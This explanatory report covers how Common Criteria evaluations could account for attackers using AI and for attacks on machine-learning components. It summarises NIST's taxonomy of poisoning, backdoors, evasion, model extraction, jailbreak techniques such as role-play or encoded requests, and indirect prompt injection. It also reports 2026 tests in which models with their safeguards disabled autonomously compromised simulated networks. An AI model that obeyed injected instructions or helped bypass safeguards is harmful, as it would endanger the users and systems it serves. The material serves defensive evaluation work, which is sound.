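# Security evaluation requirements for attacks carried out with AI systems

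## How are security products evaluated, and where does an attacker's use of AI come in?

The Common Criteria, or ISO/IEC 15408, is the international standard for specifying and evaluating the security of IT products. Governments and large organisations use it when they buy firewalls, smart cards, operating systems and other products whose security they cannot easily check. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, specifies what evaluators examine, what they test and how they reach a verdict. Agencies from twelve countries, including the US National Security Agency and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, contributed to the 2022 edition and publish it free of charge.

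Artificial intelligence creates two problems for security evaluation. An attacker can use an AI system to find or exploit weaknesses in a product, whether or not the product contains AI. An attacker can also mislead or corrupt a machine-learning model inside a product, such as one that recognises malware or matches faces. These are different problems for an evaluator because of how an ordinary evaluation runs.

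### Who takes part, and what they write down

The developer builds the product and supplies evidence about it, such as design documents, test results and sometimes source code. An independent laboratory examines the evidence and tests the product. A certification body, often a government agency, oversees the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The buyer then decides whether the result justifies trusting the product with something valuable. Common Criteria (2022) explains that many buyers lack the expertise or resources to judge a product's security and do not want to rely on the developer's word alone.

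All four need to agree on what the laboratory will evaluate, known as the target of evaluation. It may be a whole product, part of one or several products together. Everything outside it is the operational environment, which evaluators assume to be in order and do not test. Evaluators of an operating system can assume, for example, that a firewall protects it. Another laboratory may have evaluated that firewall, but the operating system's certificate does not cover it.

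The developer sets out its claims in a Security Target. This document describes the product and its boundary, then defines the security problem, which covers the threats, any policies the product must enforce, and the assumptions about its surroundings. It outlines the solution in plain language as security objectives, divided between the product and its environment. It then states the requirements in standardised wording and summarises how the product meets them. A Protection Profile applies the same reasoning to a type of product, without tying it to any one technical design. A group of buyers or specialists writes the profile once, and many developers can claim conformance to it. Add-ons called modules extend a profile to cover a particular technology.

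The Common Criteria defines a threat as an adverse action performed by a threat agent on an asset. The agent can be a hacker, an ordinary user, an accident or a computer process, so an autonomous AI agent already fits the definition. People who write a profile or Security Target can also describe the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation, but no rule determines which threats they must include. The standard treats the security problem as "axiomatic" and leaves its derivation out of scope. An evaluation therefore covers attackers who use AI only if the profile or Security Target describes them, or if the evaluator allows for AI when judging how hard an attack would be.

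There are two kinds of requirements. Functional requirements specify what the product must do, such as authenticate administrators before they change a setting. Assurance requirements specify what the developer and evaluator must do to show that the product does it, such as supply a design description or run independent tests. Only functional requirements and objectives can counter a threat. More assurance gives better grounds for believing that the product does what its Security Target describes, but it cannot add protections that the Security Target left out.

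### One threat to a firewall

The Network Device international Technical Community (ND-iTC) is a group of certification bodies, laboratories and vendors that writes requirements for network equipment. In March 2026 it published a new module for stateful traffic filter firewalls, which track each network connection and drop packets that don't belong to a permitted connection. One threat in the module, labeled T.NETWORK_ACCESS, is that an attacker on an outside network tries to reach a server that is not meant to serve that network, or to reach it through the wrong port (ND-iTC, 2026).

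In the standard's full form, an objective would come next, such as "the firewall shall let traffic through only where the administrator's rules allow it". The module contains no such sentence because it uses "direct rationale", a permitted shortcut that maps threats straight to functional requirements and leaves the product's objectives implicit.

The main functional requirement here is FFW_RUL_EXT.1, which has ten elements. The firewall must let administrators write rules based on addresses, ports and protocols, and it must apply those rules in the order the administrator chose. It must refuse any packet that matches no rule and belongs to no established connection. This must hold during startup, after a component fails, and when traffic overwhelms the network interface.

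In a companion document, ND-iTC (2026) explains how the laboratory should check all this. For each packet attribute that a rule can use, the evaluator sends traffic that the firewall should permit and traffic that it should deny. The evaluator also confirms that the firewall drops a packet that matches no rule. The evaluator checks the log and keeps a recording of the packets as evidence. While the firewall boots, the evaluator also sends it a steady stream of packets and uses a packet sniffer to see whether any get through. If the laboratory cannot successfully complete one of these activities, the whole evaluation fails, except in rare cases that the certification body must approve.

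Once the laboratory has confirmed that the filter works as described, the evaluator looks for a way around it in the vulnerability analysis. ND-iTC has the evaluator list suspected flaws from four sources: public vulnerability records, a list kept by the technical community, the evaluation team's study of the product, and automated tools. The search of public records must include the word "firewall", the main internet protocols and the product's name. The evaluator also checks component makers' websites, since a recent security patch may point to a flaw in the version under test. The community's list of extra flaws specific to firewalls is currently empty.

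### Five levels of vulnerability analysis

The firewall module requires AVA_VAN.1, the lowest of five levels. The table lists the level names from the 2026 edition of Part 3 of the standard and the attacker that the product must withstand at each level. "Attack potential" is a score for the effort an attack needs.

| Level | Name | Attack potential the product must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Vulnerability survey | Basic |
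| AVA_VAN.2 | Vulnerability analysis | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Focused vulnerability analysis | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Methodical vulnerability analysis | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Advanced methodical vulnerability analysis | High |

The evaluator sees more of the product at each of the first three levels. A survey uses mainly public information. AVA_VAN.2 adds the developer's design documents, and AVA_VAN.3 adds the implementation itself, such as source code. At the top two levels, the evaluator searches for vulnerabilities more systematically and assumes more capable attackers. Smart cards for payment and digital signatures are typical candidates for high levels.

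An evaluator can find a weakness and still pass the product if exploiting the weakness would take more effort than the chosen level covers. In the Swedish certification scheme, an evaluation at AVA_VAN.2 gives assurance against attackers with Basic attack potential, according to FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*. The evaluator reports weaknesses that need the next category of effort as "residual vulnerabilities" and does not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. If AI tools make a residual vulnerability easier to exploit, the evaluator's judgement that it was too hard to exploit may no longer be right, even though the certified product has not changed.

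### What a certificate states

A pass is narrower than the word "certified" suggests. It means that the evaluation met all the assurance requirements, and that there is therefore the specified level of assurance that the target meets the functional requirements in its Security Target. The Common Criteria advise buyers to check three things before they rely on it:

- whether the security problem in the Security Target matches their own,
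- whether their environment meets the stated objectives,
- whether they will follow the developer's guidance when they install and run the product.

If any of these fails, the buyer cannot rely on the assurance. For example, a certificate that the firewall filters by address and port would be of little help to a buyer worried about malicious attachments in permitted email, however thorough the laboratory had been. A pass also applies to the version that the laboratory examined, and later changes or discoveries can make it out of date.

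### The 2026 editions, EUCC and NIAP

The standard supplies a common vocabulary and a set of criteria. Separate certification schemes certify products against it, set the rules for laboratories, approve evaluation methods and decide which edition of the standard applies.

ISO/IEC published the newest edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026. It has five parts: the general model, a catalogue of functional requirements, a catalogue of assurance requirements, a framework for writing more specific evaluation methods, and ready-made packages of requirements. The revision is modest. For Part 1, ISO/IEC lists updated terminology, clearer rules for conformance claims and modules, and corrections. For Part 3, it lists new terminology and one developer action that was missing from the earlier text. For ISO/IEC 18045, it also reports reviewing and updating the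 evaluator's individual work steps. AI does not appear in any of these lists of main changes.

Working documents still refer to the 2022 edition. The firewall module, published two months before the new standard, claims conformance to "CC:2022", the free version. For that edition at least, using the free text or the ISO text makes no practical difference, because the core parts have the same content and technical wording, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024).

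EUCC is the European Union's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. The European Commission adopted it in January 2024 under the EU Cybersecurity Act, and it has applied since February 2025, replacing national schemes in the member states. It ties its two assurance levels to the vulnerability analysis, with "substantial" corresponding to AVA_VAN.1 or 2 and "high" to AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. At least at the lower levels, a developer can use its own Security Target without following a Protection Profile.

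The US scheme, the National Security Agency's National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), by contrast accepts products only against Protection Profiles that it has approved, and it requires "exact conformance". Under the Common Criteria, a Security Target that claims exact conformance may not add threats or requirements, or strengthen existing requirements. This makes results easy to compare, but a vendor worried about attacks on its machine-learning model cannot add that threat to its Security Target until the profile changes or NIAP approves a module that covers it.

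NIAP has also tried to stop vendors from leaving important features out of an evaluation. *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, by the testing laboratory atsec, explains that a February 2025 policy change requires evaluations to cover a product's "core functionality", which NIAP defines as the primary purpose for which a vendor markets it. Vendors must claim every profile and module that applies to that functionality. The rule has an effect only where a suitable profile exists, which limits its use for new kinds of AI product.

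The two schemes overlap in practice. The United States and many EU members belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose members accept one another's certificates within agreed limits. They also share profiles, such as the one for network devices. NIAP's PP-Module for Software-Defined Networking Controllers (2026) builds on that profile by adding requirements for these controllers.

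### AI as the attacker's tool

An AI-enabled attack can target an ordinary product, such as a version of the firewall above that contains no machine learning. An attacker could obtain a copy of the firewall's software and have an AI system search the code that reassembles fragmented packets. If the system finds a programming error, the attacker could use it to get forbidden traffic past the filter.

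Most of the evaluation documents could stay as they are. T.NETWORK_ACCESS already describes what the attacker wants, and the firewall should still refuse any packet that no rule permits. The laboratory's packet tests would give the same results, because the error appears only with an unusual sequence of fragments. AI may have changed the skill and time needed to find the error. That change belongs in the description of the threat agent, whose expertise and resources have grown, and in the vulnerability analysis, where the evaluator decides which attacks are feasible.

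Changing only one of those places would make the document inconsistent. The Common Criteria give the example of a document that names a very capable threat agent but requires little or no vulnerability analysis. A firewall profile that added a highly capable attacker with AI but stayed at AVA_VAN.1 would have the same defect.

Some attacks with AI require new security functions. If criminals can clone a customer's voice, a bank that identifies callers by voice may need a product that detects synthetic speech, and analyzing the old product more thoroughly will not add that function. But the first step is still to establish what the attacker can now do, and then whether the existing protections are enough against it.

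### AI as a component that can be attacked

An intrusion prevention system, for example, watches network traffic and blocks suspected attacks. It might use a model that learns what normal traffic looks like and blocks whatever departs from it. The standard's catalogue of functional requirements, from ISO/IEC, already includes "profile based anomaly detection", and NIAP's module for intrusion prevention systems has a component for anomaly-based functions.

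An attacker could send slightly unusual traffic for several weeks, until the model treats it as normal, and then hide the real attack in that traffic. This is called poisoning, because it corrupts what the model learns. The attacker could instead disguise the attack traffic so that the trained model misjudges it, which is called evasion. Neither attack requires the attacker to have any AI or the software to have a programming error.

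This problem arises much earlier in the evaluation, when the author draws the boundary of the target. If the boundary includes the model, its training data and its updates, the author can treat what the model has learned about normal traffic as an asset and describe threats to it. Functional requirements can then limit which traffic the system learns from, or let an administrator restore an earlier version of the model. The tests have to change as well. The firewall's rules determine the right result for each packet, so the evaluator can check each result against them. A learned detector makes some mistakes even when nobody is attacking it, so one blocked packet proves very little. To test it, the evaluator needs an agreed error rate and a realistic set of attempts to fool the model.

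If the author leaves the model outside the evaluation, the laboratory may never examine it. The firewall module from ND-iTC excludes any feature that the claimed set of requirements does not address, so a vendor could add a learned malware detector to a firewall and get the firewall certified without anyone testing the detector. When evidence about a third-party component is unavailable, the Common Criteria place the component in the operational environment and add an objective that it "works as intended". A security assistant that sends its questions to another company's language model could therefore pass on the assumption that the model resists attack.

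An attacker can also combine the two, for instance by using an AI system to generate traffic that evades the learned detector. The author must then include the threat to the model and requirements that counter it, and the evaluator must account for the attacker's AI when judging how much effort the attack would take.

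## What can a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning contribute to requirements?

The Common Criteria leave the choice of threats to the author of a Protection Profile or Security Target. A taxonomy of attacks can supply candidate threats to a machine-learning model. It sorts known attacks into classes and defines each class, so that the author, the developer and the laboratory mean the same thing by "poisoning" or "evasion".

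*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on AI systems, the access each attack needs and the weaknesses of known defences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current final edition of this taxonomy in March 2025 as NIST AI 100-2 E2025. Vassilev and colleagues want it to inform other standards, but its use is voluntary. They do not claim that it covers every attack, and they do not recommend how much risk to accept. Anyone who uses it to write requirements still has to decide which attacks matter for the product and how well the product must resist them.

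### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST first divides AI systems into predictive and generative. Predictive systems, such as malware detectors, classify, score or forecast. Generative systems, such as security assistants that answer questions about alerts, produce text, images, sound, video or code. Within each kind, NIST sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life when they happen, then by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge.

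An attack can happen while the developer trains the model or after deployment. During training, the attacker may control some of the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the training code. After deployment, the attacker usually works through the model's inputs. A laboratory that receives a finished product cannot watch the training, so it has to rely on the developer's records of where the data and model came from, or look for traces of tampering. This checking is harder for generative models because one company often trains a general model and another adapts it and builds it into a product.

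NIST lists three attacker objectives for both predictive and generative AI. An availability attack stops other users from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity attack makes the model produce the output the attacker wants. A privacy attack extracts restricted information, including the model's parameters as well as personal data, so "privacy" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary use. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth objective, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on using the system.

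Capabilities describe what the attacker can control or access. With predictive AI, the attacker may control the training data, the model, the inputs at deployment or the source code, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. NIST also distinguishes attacks in which the attacker can contribute training examples but cannot choose their labels, as when someone uploads a file to a malware-sharing service and antivirus tools label it. With generative AI, the attacker may also control a resource, such as a web page or document that the model will read while it works.

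An attacker may know everything about the model and its training data (a "white-box" attack), little or nothing (a "black-box" attack), or something in between (a "gray-box" attack). Few real attackers have complete knowledge, but researchers assume it to test a defence against the worst case.

These categories fit the Common Criteria's definition of a threat fairly well. The attacker's objective indicates the adverse action and often the asset, while the attacker's capabilities and knowledge describe the threat agent. The taxonomy has no scale for the time, skill or equipment that an attack needs, so an evaluator cannot derive an attack potential from it.

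### The main classes of attack

| Attack | What the attacker does | Access it usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input, often slightly, so that a trained model misjudges it | Control of the input, often with queries |
| Data poisoning | Inserts or changes training data, either to ruin the model or to change its answer on chosen inputs | Some of the training data |
| Backdoor poisoning | Teaches the model to react to a hidden trigger, then presents the trigger later | Training data and later inputs |
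| Model poisoning | Tampers with the model itself, for example by supplying one that already contains a backdoor | The model, or a share in training it |
| Membership inference and data reconstruction | Finds out whether a record was in the training data, or recovers the data | Queries, sometimes the model |
| Property inference | Learns a general fact about the training data, such as the share of people with a sensitive characteristic | Queries or the model |
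| Model extraction | Learns the model's design or parameters, or builds a working copy | Queries |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that make the model use excessive time or computing power | Queries |
| Direct prompting attack | Writes a prompt that makes a generative model break its restrictions or reveal hidden instructions | Queries |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a generative model will read on someone else's behalf | A web page, email or document |

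An entry in the taxonomy does not show that attackers use the technique. Researchers have demonstrated many of the evasion attacks only in the laboratory, and the attacks that do occur can be much cruder. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. None of this required the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. A testing laboratory that used only optimised inputs could miss the methods attackers use most often.

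Poisoning is harder to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training. In the documented cases, the models kept learning after release. For example, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter. Anyone writing a requirement therefore needs to know whether the product learns from its customers' data or keeps the same model until the developer releases a new one.

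### What NIST reports about defences

Cryptographers can prove that some algorithms are secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in common use. Developers therefore mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and many later fail. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting inputs designed to fool a model, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences by designing an attack for each one. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a new defence with such adaptive attacks, not only with well-known ones.

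They consider three defences against evasion the most promising, and each has a cost:

- *Adversarial training* adds misleading inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. It is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
- *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. It can guarantee that small changes will not alter the result, but only for some inputs.
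- *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a model's answer will not change within stated limits, but it is costly and does not scale well to large models.

A requirement for resistance to evasion should also set a minimum accuracy. Otherwise a developer could meet it with a detector that is harder to evade but less accurate.

Poisoning that damages the whole model usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. A targeted attack or a backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally on almost all other inputs. Filters that remove suspicious training data work better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of it. Some filters failed against subtle backdoors in malware classifiers. Backdoors in a pre-trained model can survive when another company adapts the model or gives it further safety training.

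The strongest defence for personal data is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. In its original form, it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, so a smaller ε means more privacy. In practice, the guarantee can be weak. The 2020 US census used ε = 19.61, which would allow a factor of more than 300 million under the original definition. The actual leakage may be far smaller than this worst case, so NIST recommends measuring it as well. For example, an evaluator could plant distinctive artificial records in the training data and check whether the model reveals them. Differential privacy does not protect the model itself from copying.

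Defences against prompt injection are also incomplete, and NIST suggests that designers assume the model can produce malicious output and limit the damage it could do. In theory, if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer leaves the model open to attack.

A testable requirement has to name the attacks, the attacker's access and the success rate that the buyer will tolerate. No laboratory could confirm a requirement as general as "the model shall resist evasion". Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing is still worthwhile because it can block many attacks and make successful ones too difficult for many attackers. The vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria follows the same reasoning.

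A test result may also go out of date as new attacks appear. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The taxonomy covers attacks on AI, so it does not include attacks on a firewall that uses no machine learning, even if the attacker uses the best AI system available. The grid separates the cases and gives an example of each.

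| | AI as the attacker's tool | AI as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | A model learns to recover a secret key from a chip's power use. **Not covered.** | An altered file fools a malware detector. **Covered in detail.** |
| Generative AI | A language model searches a firewall's code for errors. **Covered only where the attacker must first get around the model's restrictions.** | A security assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email. **Covered in detail.** |

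The partial entry comes from the misuse category. A Cisco blog post by two of the taxonomy's co-authors describes misuse as using a generative model for an attacker's purposes, by creating harmful content that supports cyberattacks. NIST's own definition is broader. It covers techniques for getting past a model's restrictions, whatever the attacker plans to do with the output, such as asking the model to play a role or encoding a forbidden request so that the model still understands it.

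This helps the company that runs the language model, which can turn the techniques into requirements for its own product. It does little for the firewall's evaluator, who needs to know what an attacker can accomplish once the model's restrictions are bypassed. An attacker may not need to bypass them, because anyone who can download a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and some models have few restrictions to begin with.

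The taxonomy does include AI as an attacker's tool when the target is also AI. An attacker can train a substitute model, design misleading inputs against it and then try them on the target model. In automated testing of chatbots, one model writes the attacks, a second receives them and a third judges whether they worked. Someone writing requirements can use these entries to describe an attacker who uses AI to attack an AI component.

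For the left-hand column, authors need other evidence. To describe an attacker who uses a language model, they need measurements of how it changes the time and skill an attack takes. For predictive tools, the experience of laboratories that test chips is more useful. Even in the right-hand column, the taxonomy leaves out conventional attacks on the computers where a model runs, such as breaking into a server and copying the model file. The ordinary security requirements have to cover these.

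### From an entry to a requirement

An entry in the taxonomy is too general to put directly into a Security Target. Seven steps can turn it into something that a laboratory can evaluate:

1. **Asset.** Identify what the attack would disclose, damage or disable.
2. **Attacker's access.** State what the attacker can read, change or submit, and what the attacker knows.
3. **Threat statement.** Combine the attacker, the action and the asset.
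4. **Objective.** State what the product must achieve, and what its environment must provide.
5. **Functional requirement.** Specify behaviour that an evaluator can observe.
6. **Evaluator's test.** Check that behaviour, then attempt the attack, including a version designed to beat the defence.
7. **Remaining risk.** Record what could still succeed and what the buyer should do about it.

A document that uses direct rationale, like the firewall module, would leave the product's objectives out of step 4.

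Model extraction by repeated queries, which NIST numbers NISTAML.031, shows how this works. Suppose a company runs a malware scanner on its own server. Suppliers upload files through a web page, and the scanner's model decides whether to accept or block each file. **The wording below is an illustration and does not come from any published profile.**

| Step | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Asset | The detection model, including its parameters and the boundary between files it accepts and files it blocks |
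| Attacker's access | An ordinary supplier account. The attacker can submit files and read the replies, but cannot read the model, its training data or the server's memory |
| Threat statement | T.MODEL_COPY: A supplier submits many files and uses the replies to build a copy of the model, in order to design malware that the scanner will accept |
| Objective | The scanner shall limit how closely a supplier can copy its model from its replies. The environment shall prevent suppliers from gaining physical access to the server |
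| Functional requirement | The scanner shall tell suppliers only whether it accepted or blocked a file. It shall process at most N files a day from each supplier, counted across all of that supplier's accounts, and alert an administrator when a supplier reaches the limit |
| Evaluator's test | Submit N + 1 files in one day through several accounts and confirm that the scanner refuses the last one. Then use the full allowance for D days to build a copy, and confirm that it matches the scanner's verdict on at most P percent of a new set of files |
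| Remaining risk | Suppliers could pool their results, spend more than D days or evade the scanner without making a copy |

The author first has to decide what counts as a copy. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists research in which attackers recovered a model's architecture, training settings, parameters, decision boundary or just its behaviour. According to Vassilev and colleagues, exact extraction is impossible, and even building a model with equivalent behaviour is computationally prohibitive in theory. In practice, attackers can still learn a great deal. Carlini and colleagues used queries to recover previously unknown internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models. For the scanner, a sensible measure is how often the copy agrees with it on new files, because the attacker wants to predict which malware will get through.

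Agreement can mislead, though, because two competent malware detectors will give the same verdict on most files even if neither copied the other. The evaluator should train a second model on public data, without querying the scanner, and compare it with the attempted copy. If the public model agrees with the scanner on 90 percent of the files and the attempted copy agrees on 91 percent, the queries gained the attacker very little. The author would set P with that comparison in mind and make sure the test includes difficult files.

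Under the functional requirement, the scanner withholds confidence scores because they give more information than a verdict alone. Kiribuchi and colleagues recommend withholding them as a basic precaution. They also describe tools that look for suspicious patterns of queries. If the scanner used such a tool, the evaluator would need to mix the attack queries with ordinary files and spread them over time, since a real attacker could do the same.

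A query limit that prevents copying may still leave the scanner easy to evade. Suppose N is 200 and D is 30, which gives the evaluator 6,000 queries for building a copy. Recent black-box evasion techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and some use only the scanner's verdicts. A supplier could make 1,000 queries by the fifth day. Altering malware may take more attempts than altering a photograph, because the file still has to run. Even so, the author cannot assume that a defence against extraction also covers evasion, so evasion needs to be listed as a separate threat and tested separately.

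Physical access would change the requirements again. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from a device's electromagnetic emissions, and parts of more complex ones with Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The example leaves these attacks out because it assumes the environment keeps suppliers away from the server. That assumption would be unreasonable if the developer sold the scanner as a box that any attacker could buy and open.

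The last row of the table matters because query limits and detection are weak defences. Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around them and that developers should use them "with caution". Watermarks or fingerprints in a model may help its owner prove that someone copied it, but only after the copying has happened. A buyer who needs protection from suppliers working together should know that this certificate would not provide it.

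### Sorting by technique, and MITRE ATLAS

NIST's taxonomy lists some techniques in several places. Model poisoning has three identifiers, depending on whether it harms availability, harms integrity or arrives through a supplier. Kiribuchi and colleagues at Japan's AI Safety Institute and Information-technology Promotion Agency argue that this makes the taxonomy repetitive and harder to use. They give the example of "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs", which they consider the same attack viewed in terms of different objectives.

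Their guide sorts attacks into eleven types by technique. A separate table groups harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and lists the techniques that can cause each harm. Someone worried about model theft would look under confidentiality and find "model leakage", listed with model extraction and Rowhammer.

The criticism is fair for a reader who wants to learn how the attacks work, but the repetition has some value for someone writing requirements, because one technique can threaten several assets. Prompt injection might disclose a customer's files, corrupt a database or disable a safeguard. Each would need its own threat statement, but the evaluator could test all three with much the same equipment. An author could therefore derive threats from NIST's objectives and organise the tests by technique.

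The two works sometimes label the same harm differently. NIST calls poisoning that makes a classifier useless an availability attack, while the Japanese guide lists it as a malfunction, under integrity. A threat statement avoids this ambiguity if it describes the harm itself, such as "the detector blocks most legitimate files".

The guide also adds attacks that have no NIST identifier. One is code injection, in which a model file contains malicious code that runs when someone loads the file. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a slide presentation, warns about the same danger in several common file formats. Another addition is adversarial fine-tuning, which retrains a model to remove its safeguards. NIST describes this attack in its text but does not list it in its index.

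MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, is more useful for showing that a threat is realistic. It follows the model of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, and links attackers' goals and methods to documented examples. In one case, someone submitted many similar ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, so that malware classifiers would mislabel that ransomware family. An author could cite this case to justify including a poisoning threat. ATLAS also has an entry for model extraction, but Kiribuchi and colleagues found none for several other attacks in their guide, including property inference and Rowhammer.

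Identifiers make all these sources easier to cite, and Vassilev expects NIST's index to support products that check compliance automatically. However, the index lists model extraction only under predictive AI, although the text also describes it for generative models, and it omits two identifiers that the text uses for prompt injection attacks on availability. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has also noted an error on the first page of the index.

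In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition under a new number, SP 2400-102. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and gives them a separate index. It is open for comment until December 18, 2026. Until NIST settles the new index, a profile that cites NISTAML.031 should name the 2025 edition and include its own definition of the attack.

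## What can attackers do with AI against security products today?

Tests, research results and incident reports from 2026 partly show how much stronger an attacker becomes with a language model, which someone writing a firewall profile cannot learn from NIST's taxonomy. One OpenAI model can break into a hardened simulated network without human help, typically in under a day and for less than $200. Other AI systems have found flaws in heavily audited software and in a signature scheme that experts had studied for two years. The AI-assisted attacks that organisations report are much less sophisticated and mostly exploit weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix.

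### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover from failures. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network. Its designers gave it weak defences and deliberately left a way in. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

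AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. This time the designers did not plant a route into the network. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as finding out whether a model can discover and exploit a path on its own.

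Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login credentials or internet access. AISI gave it one objective, to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. The table combines success rates from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) with times and costs from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
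|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence, but it does not mean that the model never fails. If its true success rate were 78 percent, it would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. All the runs were also on the same network.

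The models had several advantages that a real attacker might lack:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers.
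- AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards.

The router mistake matters most to anyone evaluating a firewall, because it let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, which a correctly configured firewall should reject. The test is therefore better evidence about an attacker who already has a foothold than about one who must first get past the perimeter. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

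The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so it gave the models fewer ways in but was also easier to navigate. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

How soon attackers get similar abilities depends partly on safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with restrictions on higher-risk cybersecurity help. No company can enforce such restrictions on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months in cyber capability. It later measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that this result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in capability.

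Those jumps have exceeded AISI's own forecasts. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and it tracks the longest tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of these tasks doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Over a year, the length would multiply by 2.8 at the November rate and by nearly six at the February rate.

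### A trial with people from 2024

The Zero Energy test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, a question researchers at Meta had studied two years earlier. In *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, about half of them experts in offensive security. The volunteers attempted one hacking exercise with ordinary internet access and another with help from Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest model. The model made no statistically significant difference to their performance. Llama 3 models attacking a simulated network on their own could survey it but could not break in.

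Zero Energy has made the second finding completely obsolete. The first finding still applies to Llama 3 405B, although a trial with 62 people could have missed a modest effect. It does not apply to models that can complete an attack alone. An attacker who has such a model without its safeguards may need to supply little more than a target and a goal.

The trial's design is still useful. A profile describes the attacker's expertise, but a range test without human participants cannot show how much of that expertise the model replaces. Comparing novices and experts, with and without a current model, would measure this directly.

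### Flaws in real software and hardware

Certified products are usually individual pieces of software or hardware, so evidence about entire networks is only partly relevant to them. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its definition of "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. AISI's result supports the second condition, but a product evaluator would care more about the first.

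The security company Irregular tested this ability more directly by having models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the "Elite" tier. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels poorly predict how difficult a challenge will be for a model.

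In the spring of 2026, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, collected other results in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. CERT-EU reports that Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times in several hundred attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company, succeeded twice. An autonomous system from the company AISLE found all 12 vulnerabilities that the OpenSSL project disclosed in January 2026, though experts have audited this widely used cryptographic library for years.

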